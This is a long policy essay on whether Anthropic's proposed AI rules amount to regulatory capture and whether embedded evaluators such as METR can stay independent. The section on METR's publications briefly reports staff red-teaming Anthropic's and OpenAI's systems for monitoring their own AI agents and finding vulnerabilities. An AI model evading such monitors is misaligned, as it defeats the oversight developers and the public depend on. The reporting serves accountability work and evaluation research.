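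Limited liability protects private investors too, so this part of the argument supports licensing every frontier developer, whether or not it sells shares to the public. The article's objection to the sale itself is that tens of millions of households will have a financial interest in opposing a slowdown once pension and index funds own the shares. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, which would make a pause expensive even without new shareholders. But selling shares to the public also forces a company to disclose risks it might otherwise keep private.

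Under current law, the Securities and Exchange Commission can delay a share offering but cannot block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The article therefore asks Congress to suspend share offerings by frontier developers, and then to require a federal licence with an enforceable power to pause training or deployment.

### The argument from less careful rivals

Amodei mainly answers calls for a halt by arguing that a pause is infeasible and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He has said that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence in safe AI, but in February the company dropped a written pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Coxon says people at Anthropic also expect other American companies to be less careful.

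Critics reply that every company in a race can say this. Anthropic and OpenAI can each say it about the other, and both can say it about Chinese developers, but they cannot all be the most careful.

A simple model shows when the argument holds. Suppose at most one of two companies will build superintelligence. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if the first company builds it, *r* the chance if its rival does, and *q* the chance that the rival goes ahead if the first company stops. Building is safer than stopping only if *c* < *q* × *r*. If *c* is 10 percent and *r* is 20 percent, the rival must be more than 50 percent likely to go ahead. If competition makes the first company hurry and raises *c* to 15 percent, that threshold rises to 75 percent.

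Amodei's answer therefore assumes that rivals would carry on almost regardless of what Anthropic did, and with considerably less care. Coxon doubted some of this, telling Mills that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. OpenAI chose to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, which suggests that rivals sometimes respond to restraint, although hosting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than halting.

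The argument for a halt assumes that a law or treaty could stop the rivals too. Sanders and Casar's bill would stop every American company at once, so Anthropic would no longer need to worry about OpenAI, but it would not bind China. If the American lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a halt that China did not join could erase that lead within a year. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, so it assumes that China would agree to stop or that the controls would hold it back.

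The Common Dreams article treats the race as a collective-action problem, in which each party does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. It argues that countries solve such problems through agreements with monitoring and enforcement, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It adds that AI inspectors would have physical sites to check, because a handful of factories make the most advanced chips and frontier training needs huge data centres. Inspection would become harder if developers learned to train dangerous models with much less computing power. The nuclear treaty also did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from building bombs, and if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one violation could kill everyone.

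The United States has not offered China a verifiable agreement on frontier AI, according to the article. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents but rejected closer cooperation, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". A joint pause is infeasible while Trump holds that view, whether or not China would accept one.

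## Do the rules the companies ask for favour them?

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, a company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Legislators often ask industry for drafts, and although a company invites suspicion by drafting a law it would have to follow, authorship doesn't show whom the law helps. That depends on who pays to comply, who is exempt, and who gains customers or escapes a stricter law.

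The most careful study of the question is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so a law that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public interest. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts in the study named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

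### What policy experts say the companies do

Wei held the interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think tank analysts and others. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
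| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on the prestige of technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsoring articles and co-hosting events with news outlets | 7 |
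| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to officials and candidates | 4 |

Companies on both sides of the dispute use agenda-setting, the most common channel of influence. The experts' examples included the argument that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China, and Anthropic's safety framework, because a published framework can become the default that regulators start from.

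The experts worried mostly about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said that developers had yet to turn their products into a successful business, so they had little to protect. That was reasonable in early 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have very large businesses. The other's argument has held up better. It was that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the price already keeps almost everyone out.

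A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. This is a more modest aim than shutting out rivals. Karpf makes the same point in complaining that Amodei's proposals would impose Anthropic's own practices on everyone else.

Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had already been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. The sample was small and not random, and showing the experts a list of channels may have prompted some of their answers. The numbers measure how often experts thought a channel important, not how much it changed any law, and at the time there were no American laws on frontier AI.

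### What senators heard

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for agenda-setting in 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

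Some of the examples are persuasive. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

Some of Leach's examples are weaker evidence of industry influence than Leach suggests. An Nvidia executive told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Leach cites Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker had used it at the first hearing, before the executive testified. Senators and executives may both have been repeating phrases that were common in 2023.

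Leach also argues that the belief in inevitability made senators unwilling to consider slowing development or limiting the companies' power. Yet Altman had asked for a licensing agency at the first of these hearings, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework that included one. Someone who suspects capture could say the senators took up OpenAI's request. That would be Stigler's kind of capture, in which companies want control over entry, and it is almost the opposite of what Leach describes. Congress never passed the framework.

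The study has other limits. One person did all the coding, and the study did not compare these hearings with ones dominated by other witnesses. Leach counts 21 witnesses in one place but elsewhere says that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants. The appendix also lists Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio under both academia and the technology industry, although both came to warn about AI. The industry's share of the witnesses therefore depends a good deal on how they are counted and classified.

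### What companies write to federal agencies

When an American agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider them. Scholars have worried that companies could sway the rule by supplying more technical information than anyone else, which is known as information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this happens in AI policy by counting the sources that commenters cite.

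They found 40 requests for comment on AI, from 10 federal agencies, that had led to some government response. The requests drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed anything shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations, checked its output against comments they had marked by hand, and compared different groups' comments at equal length.

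Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. A typical business comment cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

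The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups do, but they found no reliable difference. Self-citation was concentrated in a few organisations, with 38 commenters responsible for about 55 percent of it. These were thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

This is evidence against the simple story that companies overwhelm regulators with research, but weaker evidence against information capture in general. A developer that described its own unpublished test results without citing anything would look poorly informed in this data, even if it told the agency things nobody else knew. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any citation changed a rule, because many of the requests have not led to one. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, including the private meetings that Wei's experts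 ranked far above formal obstruction of the process.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a much darker picture. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most of them published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, which fits the finding that experts fear weak rules more than strict ones.

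But the total is weak evidence of how common capture is. A quarter of the articles came from a collection about regulation and capture, so some examples were to be expected. The patterns range from bribery to hyping technology and complaining of unfair rules, and many of them can occur without changing a law. Identifying them also took a lot of interpretation. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100.

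### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The companies' record on particular bills is better evidence than their narratives, because a bill states who must do what. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut down models under their control. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

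| Law | Size threshold for the main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost above $100 million | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that pass the same computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as first passed | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Amended after signing |
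| RAISE Act, as amended | The same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. If large developers wanted strict rules to keep out newcomers, they should have supported the bill and smaller companies should have opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. Investors in startups opposed it on behalf of companies that mostly fell below its thresholds.

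Exempting smaller companies did not make the bill easier to pass. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Legislators who exempt small developers to avoid accusations of regulatory capture can therefore be criticised for leaving a gap in the law.

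Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already made comparable commitments to the federal government or under European rules. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, both companies welcomed it and called for a federal law.

The developers' support grew as the duties came closer to what they were already doing. The leading companies had published safety frameworks before any state required one. This pattern fits the former staffer's account better than the theory that incumbents favour any rule that is hard to meet. It doesn't prove a selfish motive, since a sincere company would also recommend its own practices.

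A company's request for duties it does not yet meet would be harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei's November proposal includes such a duty. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) points out that the waiting period he wants in law is much longer than the one Anthropic plans to try on itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also describes his proposal as more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. However, he made the proposal in an essay, which commits Anthropic to much less than lobbying for a bill would.

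The opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against the simple form of the capture theory, in which the largest firms want licensing and expect to profit from it. It is very weak evidence against the broader form, in which companies use their influence to get whatever rules suit them, because a company can ask for regulation in general and still oppose a specific bill. OpenAI, for example, asked for a licensing agency in 2023 but opposed SB 1047, a weaker measure, in 2024.

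### Who gains if federal law overrides the states

The broader form of the theory fits preemption best. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, but both OpenAI's federal blueprint and Anthropic's leaked draft included some preemption.

A broad moratorium on state AI laws would have helped companies of every size, since some of those laws also apply to small ones. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. A federal law that overrode just these frontier laws would relieve the largest companies and do almost nothing for startups. Illinois also has frontier legislation, SB 315, and each additional state law makes a single federal rule more valuable to companies that would otherwise have to follow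 several.

Whether this favours the companies depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress passed something stricter, large developers would have to follow one strict law instead of several lighter ones. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further, which would remove most of what large developers stand to gain from preemption.

The political timing makes Amodei's change of emphasis harder to explain. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and that their leaders have joined calls for a law. Anthropic circulated its weaker draft before the November elections, and Amodei published his stronger proposal almost four weeks after them. Perhaps he was adjusting to legislators who would have demanded more anyway. But Anthropic's Anthony Cimino had already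 offered another explanation in October, when he said that some of these ideas were too new for the draft.

### What an exemption changes

Amodei answers the charge that Anthropic wants to crush startups by saying that SB 53 exempts them. To illustrate what such an exemption does, suppose that a law costs every company it covers $5 million a year, whatever the company's size.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
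|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million (10% of revenue) | Nothing |
| $500 million | $5 million (1%) | $5 million (1%) |
| $50 billion | $5 million (0.01%) | $5 million (0.01%) |

Without the exemption, the smallest company gives up a tenth of its revenue, which could easily be all of its profit, while the largest is hardly affected. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. A company gains by supporting a burden that its competitors find harder to bear, even if it bears the burden too.

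The exemption removes the cost for the smallest company but doesn't change it for the other two. The middle company still pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does. That matters for competition because a company with $500 million in revenue is much more likely to threaten the leaders soon than one with $50 million.

The exemption also creates a cliff. Suppose a company keeps 10 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue. If its revenue grows from $499 million to $500 million, it earns another $100,000 but has to pay $5 million. It won't be better off than it was at $499 million until its revenue reaches about $549 million. A gradual scale would avoid this, for example by charging mid-sized companies lower fees or letting them file simpler reports.

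Fixed costs are the hardest on small companies. Other costs, such as testing each new model, grow with a company's size and so fall more evenly on large and small companies. Even the fixed part looks small beside the cost of being a frontier developer. For a company that spends $1 billion on a training run, $5 million of compliance would add half a percent. So the expert who dismissed regulatory barriers had a point about laws like SB 53, but a weaker one about a law that could delay a release for months.

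Revenue is also an odd measure of who can afford to comply. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, though it had not sold a product. A revenue threshold treats such a company as small. An incumbent trying to block competitors would ask for the opposite. The threshold also leaves a possible safety problem, because a model can be dangerous before it earns anything.

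### Why open-weight developers may still lose

Exempting small companies helps them less if they build on open-weight models. A startup with $20 million in revenue has no obligations under a law like SB 53. But if it depends on models that a much larger company publishes for free, a rule that persuades that company to stop publishing them still hurts the startup.

SB 1047 shows how this could happen. Under the bill, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over modified versions of its model, unless someone had spent more than $10 million and a great deal of computing power on the modification. A company that has published its model can no longer watch for misuse, so it would have had to judge in advance what thousands of strangers, who usually pay it nothing, might do with the model. It would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers, because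 the drafters had already limited that requirement to models under the developer's control.

SB 53 is much easier on open developers, because publishing a framework and reporting incidents don't require control over every copy of a model. The kind of duty matters more here than the size threshold. Under Amodei's principles, regulators could block the release of a model whose safeguards had not kept pace with its abilities. A cautious regulator would probably ask for more evidence before allowing an open release than a closed one, since only the closed one could be withdrawn. Supporters of the rule would call that a proper response to a real difference in risk, but it would still give an advantage to companies with closed models, including Anthropic.

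Some of Amodei's other requests help Anthropic more directly than any safety test would. InfoCom reports that, besides limiting China's access to chips and data centres, he wants to stop shipments of chipmaking equipment and take stricter measures against distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Distillation can be far cheaper than doing the original research. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and customers can run them instead of paying for Claude. These measures would make such models more expensive to produce, at little cost to Anthropic.

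These controls fit Amodei's plan to slow down while keeping the American lead. But if Congress passed the controls without the safety rules, Anthropic would have weaker competitors and no new duties. For anyone worried about regulatory capture, that outcome deserves closer attention than the testing requirements.

### The money on both sides

The number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. In federal disclosures for 2025, the last full year, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying. Meta reported about $26 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The disclosures list topics and bills but usually not what a company asked for, so they can't show whether Anthropic lobbied for the policies it supports in its essays.

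Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who want one national framework instead of differing state laws. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. OpenAI welcomed that law while Brockman was helping to fund the campaign against Bores. Brockman gave the money personally, but the donation makes his later essay with Altman on limiting superintelligence look less convincing.

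In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who want stronger AI safeguards. That was more than six times what the company had spent on federal lobbying in 2025. One of the group's aims was to stop Congress from overriding state laws without passing stronger federal protections. Eight months later, critics such as Bores said Anthropic's own draft bill would do that.

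The people who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture have interests too. Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board, and his firm has invested in many AI startups, including the French open-weight developer Mistral. David Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm and needed ethics waivers to advise the president on AI and cryptocurrency. LeCun's company competes with the developers he criticises. Andrew Ng invests in AI startups, which gives him a reason to oppose strict rules, but he also sits on the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Nvidia sells the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China.

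Small and open developers can also lobby for favourable rules. Two of Wei's experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister known for criticising the technology industry. He later co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The exemption might have helped competition, because Mistral was a young company competing with much larger American ones. It would also have let Mistral escape rules that others had to follow, one of the outcomes Wei's experts feared most.

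An accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, citing Andreessen's and LeCun's as examples. They also cite research on Boston, where the claim that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped to justify deregulating ride-hailing. That claim may well have been true, but it was also useful to the companies that wanted to replace taxis.

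Groups other than AI developers would also try to influence a new regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and other professions whose incomes AI threatens. A regulator with broad powers might protect them by keeping useful products off the market, even if Anthropic and OpenAI had no influence over it. Limiting the regulator to a short list of catastrophic dangers would reduce both this risk and the risk of censorship that worries Sacks.

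Some safety advocates have financial ties to the industry, but these don't always predict which policies they support. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and has since campaigned to prohibit superintelligence. Such a ban would probably destroy much of the value of his investment.

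## Can evaluators inside the companies be independent?

David Sacks and Dave Karpf, who agree on little else, both distrust METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a suitable embedded evaluator. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" in the post where he told the companies to go ahead and slow down. Karpf cites an essay by S. E. Gyges, who argues that METR is neither independent nor adequately staffed, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

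Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR in 2022 as part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. For years it did not present itself as a watchdog. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude had been informal pilots, so nobody should consider that work an audit.

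### What Anthropic gave METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators*. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, but may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

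METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can make METR redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was in it. Other evaluators get less:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
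| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions | None yet |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

These terms are better than the ones Anthropic seems to have wanted. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. But in the Reuters article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

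### Who funds METR

METR says that donations fund its work, that it has not accepted money from AI companies, and that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does use significant free access to the companies' models. It also says it tries to avoid conflicts of interest and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain.

METR's rule on donations from lab employees used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged then that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

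The remaining objection is about donors who also own part of Anthropic. In September Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer, claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all the shares and he does not personally benefit from them. Neither of the foundations Bass mentioned is on METR's published list of supporters, but the list is incomplete. It does include donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor.

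An indirect stake can still be large. Protos reports an estimate that the donated holding was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic, or up to about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. A damaging report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent could then cost the foundation as much as $77 million. That is slightly more than the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*. But the foundation would bear that loss, not METR, and a donor who funds work to make AI safer has a reason to want accurate reports.

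Bass's theory is also hard to test, because both an alarming report from METR and a reassuring one would fit it. He claims that frightening stories about AI raise the value of Anthropic's shares, and also that METR's reviews are suspiciously favourable.

### Colleagues, friends and future employers

Even without any money from Anthropic, METR's staff might find it hard to be tough on people they know. AI safety is a very small world, as Karpf says. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person organisation in a Berkeley coworking space that it shares with other AI safety groups. But two members of the AI Futures Project, which is one floor up, attacked Amodei's November essay, so sharing a building with Anthropic's friends doesn't mean agreeing with Anthropic. Shared assumptions are a more likely problem than personal ties. Evaluators who worry mostly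 about loss of control may look hard for that and overlook dangers that someone outside the field would notice.

Karpf's best argument is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He writes that if embedded evaluators have the same skills but earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if their pay matches Anthropic's, the money will have to come from donors who are invested in the company.

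His figure of a fifth is hypothetical, and METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs. But base salary excludes shares, which can be worth far more at a company whose value is rising this fast. Barnes has said that soaring pay at AI companies limits METR's recruiting. Even an honest evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the people whose work they are judging.

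A waiting period between evaluating a company and working for it would help. American law bars many senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined for a year after they leave. But such a rule would make METR's jobs less attractive, and Business Standard reports that Barnes cannot hire enough researchers even with the money METR has raised.

### Six people, and access Anthropic can withdraw

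Six people cannot read everything a frontier developer produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and watch whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

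More staff would not solve the problem that Gyges raises. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR could lose that access, its best source of information for future reports, if it published something the company resented. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

METR has given evidence of this pressure itself. After the July attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated OpenAI's agents. Reuters reports that they had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings but, to their credit, acknowledged that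 the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls.

OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less freedom than Anthropic's gives METR. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

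Many evaluators have had much worse terms than these. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

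### What METR has published against developers' interests

METR's publications are better evidence of its independence than its connections are. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system too. Both companies had agreed to these exercises to find weaknesses, so publishing the results was only mildly against their interest.

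In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research. METR published this review alongside an updated one that covered changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers could see its original objections. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR in October also questioned the methods of Anthropic's August risk report, though it agreed that the risk was low.

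METR's November report, which found that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, is harder to interpret. The finding was embarrassing for a company whose chief executive was calling for everyone to slow down. But it also supported his case for a law and showed prospective shareholders that the company was progressing rapidly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

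*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety framework, the company already seemed to have crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic wrote that threshold itself, and METR had seen enough of the company's internal data to challenge Anthropic on it.

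McCandlish said that the details Anthropic withheld from the report might have helped others to go faster. Mowshowitz points out that the withheld details included METR's analysis of what might stop the acceleration. Such redactions may well be justified, but they mean readers have to trust METR on one of the most important points. This work began before the October agreement, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use its narrower right to redact.

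METR's record is evidence against the claim that it simply serves Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding threatened to stop a release or cost Anthropic billions of dollars, because no published review has yet had that effect.

### Arthur Andersen and the bank examiners

Karpf expects embedded evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen's staff worked in Enron's offices, and some of them took jobs at the company. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen could therefore have lost one of its best customers by reporting honestly.

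The comparison with Enron's auditor fits where METR's staff work and their job prospects, but not METR's income, because METR takes no fees from Anthropic. The Enron case also doesn't quite support Karpf's conclusion that monitoring fails without government enforcement, because the law already required Enron to have an independent audit. But the law let Enron choose its auditor and buy consulting from the same firm. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors and banning many kinds of consulting for audit clients. A law that required only that each AI company have an evaluator could fail in the same way as the audit requirement did at Enron.

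Anthropic prefers to compare METR to the examiners who work inside the largest banks. Karpf answers that the government requires banks to host those examiners, and he is right that this makes a large difference. Federal law lets examiners see a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can order the bank to change its behaviour or remove its managers. METR has no such powers, and Anthropic could end its access. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to host evaluators, which would secure their access if the company could not dismiss evaluators it disliked.

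Bank examiners sometimes fail even though they have legal authority. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the problems but didn't force the bank to fix them in time. The public knew little of this because American bank examiners' findings are confidential by law. METR's right to publish gives it an advantage over bank examiners, because a warning is harder to leave unresolved when investors, journalists and legislators can read it.

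The banks also pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees, but an individual bank has little influence over its examiners because it cannot choose them or stop paying. Industry money is a greater threat to independence when the company being examined controls who receives it.

### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this idea in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing customers.

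The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians revisited some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

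Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn of violations. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so replacing bad auditors does not fully explain the improvement.

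The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can matter more than their character. It cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. That makes the results harder to apply to AI, where some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

Central payment would do little for METR, which already refuses the companies' money, but it would do more for evaluators that charge. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work, and a central fund could pay them without letting the developer decide whether to hire them again. Random assignment would help METR more, because METR could lose access if it offended a developer. It would have less reason to worry about offending Anthropic, for example, if a regulator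 chose Anthropic's next evaluator.

But random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators. A developer would still have a one in two chance of getting the organisation it preferred if only two were equally suitable, compared with one in ten if there were ten. The current evaluators also have different specialties, such as biology for SecureBio and what happens inside a model for Goodfire. The companies could make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each assignment would shrink an already small pool.

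Repeat checks are also harder for AI than for a chimney. A second technician can measure the same smoke, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model is aligned. A second team could still rerun a test for dangerous abilities or check whether the first had received complete records. A regulator could plant known flaws in a test system and count how many the evaluators found. These checks would catch careless or dishonest work, but they would not settle honest disagreements about how to interpret a model's behaviour.

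### Who should choose the evaluators?

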